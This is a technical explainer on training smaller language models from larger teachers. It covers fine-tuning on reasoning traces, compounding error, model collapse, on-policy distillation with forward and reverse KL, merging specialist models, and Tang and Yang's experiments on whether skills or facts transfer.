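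Adding more traces keeps improving the student model, but each further gain of the same size takes more traces than the last. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion weights, on OpenThoughts3. With 400,000 prompts, the model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, its score had followed a log-linear curve, so each doubling of the data added the same number of points. The lab extended that curve to estimate that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

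The 2 million figure is an extrapolation that nobody at the lab tested, unlike the 60%, which was measured. If it is right, going from 60% to 70% takes five times as much data. There is good evidence that 70% is achievable, because DeepSeek distilled its updated R1 into a model of the same size that reached 86%. However, DeepSeek didn't publish how many prompts that took.

Most of the computation goes into writing the examples. The lab estimates that the teacher used $8.5 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations to answer 400,000 prompts, and that training the student took $3.8 \times 10^{20}$. Anyone who downloads an existing dataset needs only the computation for training. LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning on a dataset this large, as expected from Schulman's earlier results.

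### Compounding error

A student trained on a teacher's text practises only in situations that the teacher reaches. Suppose the student drops a minus sign while solving a problem on its own. The teacher rarely does this, so the training text has few examples of what to do next. The student is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the training text. Thinking Machines Lab compares the method to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions that a novice seldom reaches.

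Robotics researchers had studied this problem long before language models. Ross and Bagnell proved the classical result in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates it. Let a task have $H$ steps, each worth at most one point, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the student's choice differs from the expert's at a step. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, the student's expected loss compared with the expert is at most about

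$$\min\{H,\; \epsilon H^2\}$$

The squared term arises because the student can't recover from its mistakes. For example, suppose a driver has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaving the road at each step and can't return to it. It would spend an average of 4.9 steps off the road on a 100-step route and 18.8 on a 200-step route, nearly four times as many. The bound allows 10 and 40. If the driver could correct every mistake at the next step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

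An algorithm called DAgger tries to keep the student's error from growing with the square of the task's length by asking the expert what to do in the situations the student gets into. This helps in tasks where the student can recover from a mistake, but *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that it doesn't help in the worst case. If a single mistake sends a car over a cliff, for example, the expert's advice comes too late.

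More recent theory is kinder to plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses students trained with log loss, the same loss that fine-tuning uses, on an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation. The change is to consider the whole attempt at once. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the student departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt, and $R$ the most that an attempt can be worth. Then

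$$\text{expected loss} \le \delta R$$

On a mathematics problem worth one point, a student that departs from its teacher in 1% of solutions loses at most 0.01 points per problem, whether the solution has 100 steps or 10,000. This bound alone doesn't show that length is harmless, because a longer solution gives the student more chances to go wrong. However, the fraction of solutions in which the student departs from its teacher, $\delta$, can fall with the number of example solutions at a rate that doesn't depend on their length. Roughly speaking, this is because a longer example also contains more decisions to learn from.

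The 2010 bound is still correct for a student known only to have a certain error rate per step, but the newer result means that length alone doesn't make a task hopeless for imitation. That result requires a student that can represent the expert's behaviour, though, and a small model copying a large one often can't. Language models also usually pick their tokens at random, so they don't quite fit the result's assumption about the expert.

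The success of training on reasoning traces gives some idea of how serious the problem is in practice. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working per problem. If a student wrote as much and each token had a one-in-1,000 chance of permanently ruining the solution, it would succeed about once in 6,600 attempts. To solve 70% of the problems, it would have to make fewer than one such error in about 25,000 tokens. Students probably make many more errors than that and recover from most of them. R1's traces may teach them to recover, because R1 often stops to check a step and starts again, so the traces contain corrections as well as mistakes.

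### When good traces make a student worse

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models often did better when trained on short traces than on long ones, and with a smaller teacher than with a larger one. The disadvantage of long traces tended to be greater for base models than for instruction-trained models, and smaller for models that specialised in mathematics. This is consistent with the results for DeepSeek's student with 1.5 billion weights, which started from a mathematics version of Qwen and did well when trained on R1's traces.

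Distillation can also make a small student worse at tasks its training data doesn't cover. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained students on questions about images, using a teacher with 27 billion weights. Distillation raised the scores of a student with 0.8 billion weights by 0.9 points on 16 image tests, but lowered them by 2.5 points on 15 tests of text and video. A student with 9 billion weights lost only 0.3 points on the text and video tests. These students learned by matching the teacher's probabilities, so the result is only indirect evidence about training on text alone.

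A teacher's style may be an obstacle as well as its size. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the programming of Qwen3-8B, already a capable reasoning model, by training it on 80,000 answers from OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, but the student got worse. The researchers attributed this to a difference in style. Qwen3-8B tends to begin with phrases like "Okay, let's see", which GPT-OSS does not, and training on the teacher's text forces the student to change thousands of such habits unrelated to programming.

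A remedy called TESSY has the student and teacher models write each example together. The student begins with up to 20 tokens. A small classifier finds the point where the text changes from connecting phrases to problem-solving, and the program deletes everything after it. The teacher continues from there until its text turns into connecting phrases, when the student takes over again. The two keep alternating, and the student writes the final answer. About 78% of the tokens still come from the teacher.

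| Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench (2024–25 problems) | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.1 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| After training on the teacher's text | 41.3 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| After training on jointly written text | 62.9 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

The effect is large, but style may not be the only cause. Huang and colleagues also scored the training answers themselves. Under the same length limit, the jointly written answers scored about 11 points higher than the teacher's own, apparently because the student's influence made the teacher finish sooner. The students in the last row therefore had examples that were both better and more familiar. A comparison between teachers gives the style explanation some independent support. Joint writing beat the teacher's own text by 16.8 points with GPT-OSS as the teacher and by 3.5 with R1, but by only 1.1 with a large Qwen model, whose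 style is presumably closest to the student's.

A clash like this might also explain why Guha and colleagues found in *OpenThoughts* that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 is the stronger model on several of their tests. The student averaged 71.6 on mathematics tests when it learned from QwQ's answers to the mathematics questions, against 64.8 with R1's. QwQ and the student both come from the Qwen team, but Guha and colleagues didn't test whether the shared origin was the reason.

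The harm depends on the reasoning habits the student already has. The same GPT-OSS answers that harmed Qwen3-8B improved its base model, which had no polished reasoning habits to disrupt. But the improved base model still performed well below Qwen3-8B without this training, so going back to the base model to avoid disrupting those habits would have produced a weaker model.

### Copies of copies

Student models become teachers when their text is used to train later models. Each round of copying loses a little of the text's variety. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a text, and a model trained on it writes 1,000 words for its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear. A successor that learned only from those 1,000 words would then never use it, and neither would any later model in the line. Common words rarely disappear this way, so the text becomes more uniform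 with each generation.

Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The result got a lot of attention as a forecast of what would happen once the web filled with AI-written text.

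But the forecast depends on throwing the human text away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the degradation was minor. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues took this further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), where each generation's text joined the existing pile instead of replacing it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could calculate the outcome. If the first model's error is $E_1$, the error after $n$ generations is

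$$\text{replacing: } n\,E_1 \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: at most } \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right)E_1$$

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large with replacement and at most 1.55 times as large with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65 times, however many generations follow. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly, getting steadily worse with replacement but not with accumulation.

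A drawback of accumulation is that the dataset grows every time. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examined a more realistic case, in which the dataset grows but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. With each new model, real text makes up a smaller share of the training sample. Performance declined, but slowly, and without the collapse that came from discarding the real data.

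Commercial developers are probably closer to accumulating data than to replacing it, since they still have their original human text and keep using it alongside generated text. They also filter what models generate. A program that rejects wrong answers or code that doesn't run adds information that the previous model didn't supply, so mistakes need not build up from one generation to the next. Filtering does less to protect variety, because it can't add correct but unusual solutions that no teacher wrote.

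## Having the teacher grade the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on its teacher's text gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades every token. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to a chess coach who marks each of a novice's moves on a scale from "blunder" to "brilliant". RL is closer to playing without a coach, because the feedback usually covers only the final result.

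### One training step

Each step of training has four parts:

1. The student writes a rollout, choosing each token according to its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the rollout and computes the probability that it would have given to each of those tokens.
3. A program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's. The result is the token's grade.
4. Training makes tokens with positive grades more likely and tokens with negative grades less likely. The updated student then writes new rollouts.

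If $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, the grade of token $y_t$ after prompt $x$ is

$$A_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a student has to work out 12 − (3 − 5) and writes "12 − 3 − 5 = 4". The student gave the second minus sign a probability of 0.6, but the teacher gives it only 0.03, because it would almost always have written a plus there. The minus sign therefore gets a heavy penalty, with a grade of log 0.03 − log 0.6, or about −3.0. The "4" follows correctly from the mistaken line, so both models give it a high probability and its grade is close to zero. RL would have marked down every token of the attempt equally.

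In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treated a riddle about ice cubes in a frying pan as an arithmetic problem and did not account for the ice melting. The heaviest penalties fell on tokens that began the misleading phrases. The final answer was wrong but got no penalty, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

If we average the penalty over all the tokens that the student might have chosen, we get the reverse KL divergence:

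$$\sum_i q_i \,(\log q_i - \log p_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Training on these grades therefore pulls the student towards the teacher in the situations that the student itself gets into.

Grading a text takes less compute than writing one, because the teacher can score the whole text in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token it writes. The teacher can also grade unfinished answers, so training can use short or partial rollouts. However, the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the student chose, and some owners hide these. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a workaround called GAD, which needs only the teacher's text. GAD trains the student against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's.

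### From DAgger to Qwen3

The idea of correcting a learner in situations it reaches by itself goes back to DAgger, which Ross and colleagues published in 2010. DAgger adds an expert's corrections to the training data, retrains the student, and repeats the process. A language model can make thousands of choices in one answer, too many for a person to label, but another model can grade them all.

Two methods from 2023, GKD and MiniLLM, brought the idea to language models. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) compares the updates the two methods make. GKD scores a token only by how the teacher's and student's probabilities differ at that point. MiniLLM also counts the differences at all later tokens, so a token that leads into a bad passage is penalised for it too. Thinking Machines Lab also tried counting later tokens, but saw no improvement and kept the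 simpler version.

In 2025 the Qwen team used on-policy distillation for small models in its Qwen3 series. Thinking Machines Lab built on that work in a post that October.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence gives different results depending on which model's choices it averages over. Suppose a teacher is about to begin a solution. Two methods would work equally well and a third is a mistake. The table compares two students that both fall short of the teacher, in different ways:

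| | Good method 1 | Good method 2 | Mistake | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices and gives student A the lower loss. Student B gets a large penalty because it almost never uses a method that the teacher uses half the time. Student A makes the mistake a third of the time, but this hardly counts because the teacher makes it so rarely. Reverse KL averages over the student's own choices, so the frequent mistake counts heavily against student A. Student B's penalty for neglecting the good method is small because it seldom tries that method.

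Student B is the safer choice for a long solution. If the solution involves three such decisions in a row, student B avoids the mistake at all three about 94% of the time, compared with about 30% for student A. But student B's attempts are less varied. On a problem that only the second method can solve, student B takes 50 attempts on average to try that method once, while student A takes about three.

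Reverse KL also has trouble teaching the student behaviour it rarely produces. Armandpour and colleagues point out that the size of the update depends on the student's current probability for a token. If the teacher gives each of two methods a probability of 50% and the student gives one of them 0.1%, forward KL raises the neglected method's logit by about 0.5, while reverse KL raises it by about 0.007, before multiplying by the step size. Thinking Machines Lab therefore fine-tunes on teacher-written text first to make new behaviour possible, then uses on-policy distillation to refine it.

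Developers can choose the divergence separately from who writes the text, though they usually pair student-written text with reverse KL. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering tasks, describes using forward KL on the student's own rollouts. The loss compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for each of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and treats all other tokens as a single group.

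### What it costs

The Qwen team compared RL and on-policy distillation on a model that had already learned from teacher-written text. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces these results from its report:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a teacher | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

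Distillation produced the better model with about a tenth of the GPU hours. That model scored almost seven points higher on AIME, or about two problems out of 30, but only two points higher on GPQA.

Thinking Machines Lab started from its 8-billion-weight model, which had reached 60% on the 2024 AIME after training on 400,000 written solutions. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps, using roughly 77,000 prompts. The lab estimated that this took about a ninth of the computation needed to reach 70% by training on more written solutions if those solutions already existed, and about a thirtieth if a teacher had to write them.

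That comparison relies on the lab's untested extrapolation to 2 million prompts. It also counts only the computation after the model reached 60%. If we add the computation needed to reach 60% to both totals, the saving falls from thirtyfold to about 4.4-fold.

None of these figures includes the computation used to produce the teacher. In another experiment, the same lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps. Shorter rollouts and smaller batches reduced computation further, and the lab puts the total reduction at 50 to 100 times. But the teacher first needed those 70 steps of RL, so distillation reduced computation only for later models that could learn from it.

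Running the teacher alongside the student also takes a lot of hardware. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) avoided this by collecting one rollout per problem from the student before on-policy training began. The teacher graded these rollouts once, and training reused its stored probabilities. For an 8-billion-weight student, this cut the compute needed from 120 GPU hours to 30. The student scored 69.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 68.5% for ordinary on-policy distillation.

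The student may not need to write new rollouts throughout training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that rollouts saved from the initial student worked better than fresh ones when the student and teacher had little in common at the start. It attributes this to the student's new rollouts, which can drift towards text unlike anything the teacher would write. The training text should therefore be close to the student's own writing without being too unlike the teacher's.

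### Why grading every token might help

Thinking Machines Lab explains the saving partly by how much information the feedback carries. In RL, marking an attempt right or wrong gives at most one bit, however long the attempt, and less if the outcome was predictable. For a student that succeeds 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. Distillation grades each token separately, so the number of bits can grow with the length of the attempt.

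The lab's other explanation is that RL uses most of its computation on search. It has to find a good strategy by chance, then test small changes to see which ones help. Distillation can teach the student the final strategy directly, skipping the ones that RL tried along the way.

Some results support the idea that a distilled student can learn a lot from one attempt. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME. When NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, it found no benefit from using several attempts per prompt. By contrast, the RL method in the earlier DeepSeek example gets no signal without several attempts to compare.

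More feedback does not always produce more learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared grading only the token the student chose with comparing the teacher and student on up to 64 candidate tokens at each position. The two methods worked about equally well, although the second gives far more feedback per attempt. *MOPD* (2026), a study of on-policy distillation with several teachers, also found little difference.

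Others have found that the extra candidates help. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small document-reading model (0.8 billion weights) that learned better from several candidates per position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that grading only the chosen token gave noisy updates and often made training unstable, so DeepSeek used the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. These results can be consistent if the extra candidates mainly reduce noise, which matters more in some training runs than in others.

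Longer attempts also stop helping past a certain length. Li and colleagues trained the same student with different limits on the length of its answers. Limits of 500 and 1,000 tokens gave it too little to learn from, and 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, where each attempt had the most grades, results levelled off or got worse.

The bits argument gives an upper limit on what an attempt could teach, but it's a poor guide to what the student learns. The search explanation fits the under-10-step result well, since the teacher in that experiment had already done the searching. But the student had two advantages, a finished strategy to copy and a grade for every token. Comparing it with a student that gets only the teacher's total grade for each attempt would show how much the per-token grades contribute.

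### Merging specialists into one model

In 2026 several developers adopted on-policy distillation to combine specialists. They train separate copies of a model with RL, each on a subject such as mathematics or programming, and then distil them all into a single student. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report by the chip company NVIDIA, RL on every subject at once had become difficult because, as the number of subjects grows, each gets only a few examples per batch and balancing them becomes harder.

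For V4, DeepSeek replaced its earlier mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers. Comparing the student's and teachers' probabilities across the whole vocabulary created a storage problem, because each teacher assigns a probability to more than 100,000 tokens at every position. DeepSeek instead stored the values from each teacher's last layer and recomputed the probabilities when needed.

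*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists with 250 billion weights each. Only one of these teachers grades each rollout, so the computation for grading doesn't grow with their number. The twelve don't fit on the processors together, so the system keeps them in ordinary memory and loads one at a time. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a simpler version with seven specialists, in which the teacher supplies only the probability of each token the student chose.

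Xiaomi used the same general approach for its 309-billion-weight MiMo-V2-Flash. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) presents it as an alternative to averaging weights or fine-tuning on the specialists' text. According to *MOPD*, the merged model matched or exceeded its teacher on most tests. For the later MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi added a frozen copy of the student to the teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that this copy keeps the student from drifting on prompts where the specialists would push it toward unfamiliar outputs. Xiaomi also added RL rewards for correct outcomes so that the teachers' ability wouldn't limit the student's.

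NVIDIA's report gives the most detailed results. It used more than ten teachers and two rounds of distillation, and trained some new specialists from the improved student in between. The last column shows how much of the gap between the student and its specialist teacher the process closed:

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
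| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The student learned tool use much better than it learned to answer the exam questions. According to NVIDIA, this is because on-policy distillation works best when the student already produces good behaviour some of the time, so the teacher can make it more frequent. The exam teacher had trained on 40 billion tokens, mostly reasoning text from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which the student had never seen. If the student never writes a certain line of reasoning, the teacher cannot grade it. This is consistent with reverse KL making only small updates for rare tokens. The student may also have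 lacked some of the facts, as the exam depends heavily on obscure knowledge.

On Terminal Bench the student outperformed its teacher. NVIDIA suggests that skills from the office-work specialist helped with data-science tasks. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) offers a more general explanation. A teacher may be good at judging the next step but still do badly on its own because its earlier steps tend to lead to bad states. A student graded on its own attempts can learn from the teacher's judgments without copying those earlier steps.

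*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses what happens when a student learns from several teachers that disagree. If a confident expert gives a correct step a probability of 0.98 and an undecided teacher gives it 0.5, a student that minimises its total forward KL learns the average, 0.74. One that minimises reverse KL learns about 0.88, which is closer to the expert. But if the expert gives the step 0.9 and a mistaken teacher gives it 0.001, forward KL leads to 0.45 and reverse KL to only 0.09. Sending each prompt to a single specialist avoids such conflicts, provided the right specialist is chosen.

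It's not clear that merging specialists requires on-policy distillation. DeepSeek says its method avoids the losses common with weight merging and mixed RL. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites another study in which well-tuned training on the teachers' own text did just as well, and weight merging recovered most of the gains. The weight-merging results in earlier sections varied a lot by task, so both accounts could be right about the models they cover.

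### A model as its own teacher

A teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Fine-tuning on new material often damages old skills, and the earlier version still has them. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-8B, which it wanted to turn into an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. It measured knowledge with questions about the documents and chat skills with IFEval, the test of following instructions:

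| Qwen3-8B | Internal questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last row, the original Qwen3-8B graded the retrained model's responses to ordinary chat prompts. This restored most of the lost ability to follow instructions. Knowledge of the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%, although the chat prompts were unrelated to them. The retrained model may have learned more from the documents than it could express until its ability to answer questions recovered. The test covered only one model and one company's documents, so it is unclear how well the result would hold elsewhere.

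Mixing chat answers from the original model into the training data had not been enough to prevent the loss. The lab even found that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers made it worse at following instructions. This may be because any small batch of answers differs by chance from the model's usual behaviour. Each update moves the model slightly away from its starting point, and the fixed answers fit it less and less well. In on-policy distillation, the teacher stays the same, and training keeps moving the student back towards the teacher's behaviour.

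Developers of commercial models face the same problem when training has many stages. Li and colleagues list Zhipu AI's GLM-5 among the models trained with on-policy distillation, which Zhipu used to recover skills lost between stages. NVIDIA also included an earlier version of the student among its teachers, for subjects that no specialist covered. Its paper *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports using such a teacher for 10% of one distillation stage.

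Self-distillation can also teach new skills if the teacher gets extra information. For example, a developer gives one copy of the model a problem and its solution, and another copy only the problem. The second copy writes an attempt and the first grades it. Both copies have the same weights, but the one with the solution can more easily find where the attempt goes wrong. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* credits this method with better reasoning and more efficient training than learning from written answers, without a larger teacher.

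The best hint depends on the model and the question. Armandpour and colleagues measured how well a teacher's grades pointed towards correct answers. For a student with 1.7 billion weights, a summary of the solution scored nearly twice as high as the full solution. For a student with 0.6 billion, the summary did slightly worse, perhaps because the smaller model needed every step. Adding a wrong solution to the hint hurt on simple questions but helped on hard mathematics.

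### Teachers that don't suit the student

A higher test score doesn't make a model a better teacher. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion weights as the student and tried two teachers that were about equally good at mathematics. One was a copy of the student that had been trained further with RL, and distillation closed more than 80% of the gap between the student and this teacher. The other, DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion weights, was slightly better at mathematics, but the student learned nothing from it.

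Giving DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model extra RL produced a teacher of the same size that did help, so size alone wasn't the obstacle. Li and colleagues conclude that the model without the extra RL had little to teach the student because both had learned from the same data.

The researchers then reversed the experiment, making the RL-trained model the student and its own earlier version the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from RL. When they replaced the teacher with the plain 7-billion-weight model, which scored higher than the student, the student fell just as far. On-policy distillation makes the student behave like its teacher, whether or not this improves its answers.

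The two models also need compatible reasoning habits. Li and colleagues measured how many of the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position were also among the teacher's top 16. This overlap rose from about 72% to over 91% in successful runs but barely changed in failing ones. When the teacher was poorly matched, first fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers raised the overlap and improved the final results.

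NVIDIA found the same problem with specialists that had gone through different fine-tuning from the student. A short warm-up on the specialists' training data raised the post-distillation BrowseComp score from 33.0 to 44.4, but the Humanity's Last Exam score barely changed, from 26.3 to 26.7. In *MOPD*, replacing the mathematics specialist with a much larger outside model made training unstable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps.

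Using different teachers to write solutions and to grade the student's attempts also seems to lower the student's scores. Wu and colleagues tried every combination of two teachers, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, with an 8-billion-weight student. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student scored 68.5% on AIME when Qwen3-32B did both jobs and 66.5% when QwQ-32B did both. The mixed runs reached 64.8% and 65.0%. With stored rollouts, switching from Qwen3-32B to QwQ-32B lowered the score by as much as 6.8 points.

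Thinking Machines Lab's run mixed teachers this way, taking solutions from QwQ-32B and grades from a Qwen3 model, and still reached 70%. The two studies used different training settings, so this doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, but it suggests that mismatched teachers need not do much harm. In ordinary distillation, the mismatch lowered the score by about one AIME problem out of 30.

### Long attempts and misleading grades

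The teacher grades text that it would not have written, and the text becomes less familiar as the student's mistakes accumulate. To test how far into an attempt the teacher could still help, Li and colleagues took student attempts longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the teacher finish. The teacher's continuations were correct more often than the student's by 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens of the student's work, but by only 2 points after 16,000 tokens.

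Training eventually became unstable in the runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 tokens. With the 15,000-token limit, the student's answers first became erratic at the end, and the problem then spread towards the beginning. Li and colleagues suspect that this could limit on-policy distillation for long reasoning and for tasks with many rounds of tool use.

Yet NVIDIA allowed rollouts of up to 192,000 tokens for Nemotron 3 Ultra and got some of its largest gains on long tasks with tools. Its student model was much larger, and NVIDIA warmed it up first and limited how far any one update could change it. When an attempt drifts, tool output may also help by bringing it back to something familiar to the teacher, although NVIDIA didn't test this. The collapse at 10,000 tokens may therefore be due more to small models and one training recipe than to the method in general.

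The teacher can also continue the student's attempts, rather than only grade them. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, the student collapsed when trained on the teacher's advice for just one next token. Training worked better when the teacher wrote a short continuation from a point the student had reached, and the student learned from that text. This still trains the student in its own situations, but also shows it several steps of a recovery.

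Even in a short attempt, many grades have nothing to do with correctness. A teacher may prefer "4" where the student wrote "four", or "so" where it wrote "therefore", and these preferences can't be told apart from real corrections by looking at the grades. Armandpour and colleagues tried to separate the two. At points where a student's attempts diverged, they had the student finish the answer many times from each possible next token and counted how often it succeeded. This took at least 45,000 extra attempts per question. They then compared the direction in which the teacher pushed the student with the direction that would most increase the student's chance of success.

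The measure runs from −1, where the teacher pushes the student directly towards failure, to +1, where its guidance is ideal. On a reading test, the average for the student with 1.7 billion weights was 0.058 on attempts that ended in a wrong answer and 0.001 on those that ended in a right one. The averages for the smaller student were 0.044 and 0.011. Most of the push was therefore in directions unrelated to success, and the teacher gave hardly any useful guidance on attempts that ended in a right answer.

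Low averages can still add up to a large improvement over thousands of tokens, which may be why on-policy distillation works despite so much noise. The results also suggest that the teacher should mainly grade failed attempts. But Armandpour and colleagues measured the grades without training on them, so they didn't test whether a student would learn faster that way.

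## Which abilities cross from teacher to student

On-policy distillation can raise a student's scores even though many of the teacher's grades have little to do with correctness. But a higher score doesn't show what the student has learned. A competition problem may require a theorem that is new to the student, or only familiar theorems used in the right order. Ordinary tests mix the two kinds of problem, and nobody can list everything a pretrained model already knows.

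### Separating facts from skills

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, got around this by inventing the facts. Each fact is a table that gives a random digit for every pair of digits, 100 entries in all. The model uses a table to combine two four-digit numbers, one position at a time. With table 1, for example,

$$1234 \circ_1 5678 = 8495$$

because the table turns 1 and 5 into 8, 2 and 6 into 4, 3 and 7 into 9, and 4 and 8 into 5. No rule connects the entries, so the model has to memorise them.

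The skill is using several tables in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the result of the step before. In a tree, the model works out separate branches and joins them later. The same four numbers and three tables can form either one:

| Step | Chain: ((1234 ∘₁ 5678) ∘₂ 9012) ∘₃ 3456 | Tree: (1234 ∘₁ 5678) ∘₃ (9012 ∘₂ 3456) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1234 ∘₁ 5678 = 8495 | 1234 ∘₁ 5678 = 8495 |
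| 2 | 8495 ∘₂ 9012 = 7688 | 9012 ∘₂ 3456 = 9508 |
| 3 | 7688 ∘₃ 3456 = 7701 | 8495 ∘₃ 9508 = 7122 |

In the last step of the tree, the model has to retrieve 8495, which it found before starting the second branch. The actual tests used seven steps.

Tang and Yang created four students by fine-tuning models with 0.6 billion to 7 billion weights on chains and on 20 of 25 tables. The students solved under 2% of trees with unfamiliar shapes and answered almost no queries about the five held-out tables. Tang and Yang then trained copies of each student further to make teachers. One teacher learned the held-out tables, another learned trees built from the 20 known tables, and a third learned both. All three were nearly perfect at what they had learned. An unchanged copy of the student served as a control. The teachers then graded the students' own attempts using reverse KL.

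These are the averages over the four models. "Unseen" trees have shapes that appeared neither in the teacher's training nor in the distillation.

| What the teacher had learned | Test | Single answer correct | Correct within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Unseen trees | 79.10% | 88.11% |
| Nothing new (control) | Unseen trees | 0.72% | |
| Held-out tables | Single queries | 13.12% | 15.74% |
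| Held-out tables | Chains of held-out tables | 0.54% | 2.58% |

The students learned the skill well but did not learn most of the new facts. They already knew every table in those trees, so they gained the ability to combine the tables. The result was the same with the teacher that had learned both tables and trees.

An answer counts only if all four digits are right, so a student that wrote 0135 instead of 8135 got no credit. This scoring rule may also explain why extra attempts helped so little. Tang and Yang report that when an answer depended on a held-out table, the students spread their probability over digits they couldn't tell apart. A student guessing three of the four digits at random would have only about a 3% chance of getting all three right at least once in 32 attempts.

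The direction of the KL divergence seems to determine how well facts pass from teacher to student. Reverse KL barely raises the probability of a token that the student almost never chooses, and Tang and Yang argue that a student gives the right answer almost no probability if it doesn't know the fact. When they switched two of the models to forward KL, the score on single queries rose from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. The scores were almost the same, at 54.05% and 93.00%, when they used forward KL on text written by the teacher.

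For trees, it did matter who wrote the text. Training on the student's own attempts made correct solutions more probable in all four comparisons, and made the student's answers more accurate in three. The direction of KL mattered much less, at least for Qwen3-4B trained on its own attempts:

| Training method | New facts, from the facts teacher | Unseen trees, from the tree teacher |
|---|---|---|
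| No distillation | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Reverse KL | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Forward KL | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| ToDi | 64.3% | 86.4% |

ToDi mixes forward and reverse KL in proportions it sets separately for each token in the vocabulary. It did best on both tests, but two other mixtures left the factual score below 14%.

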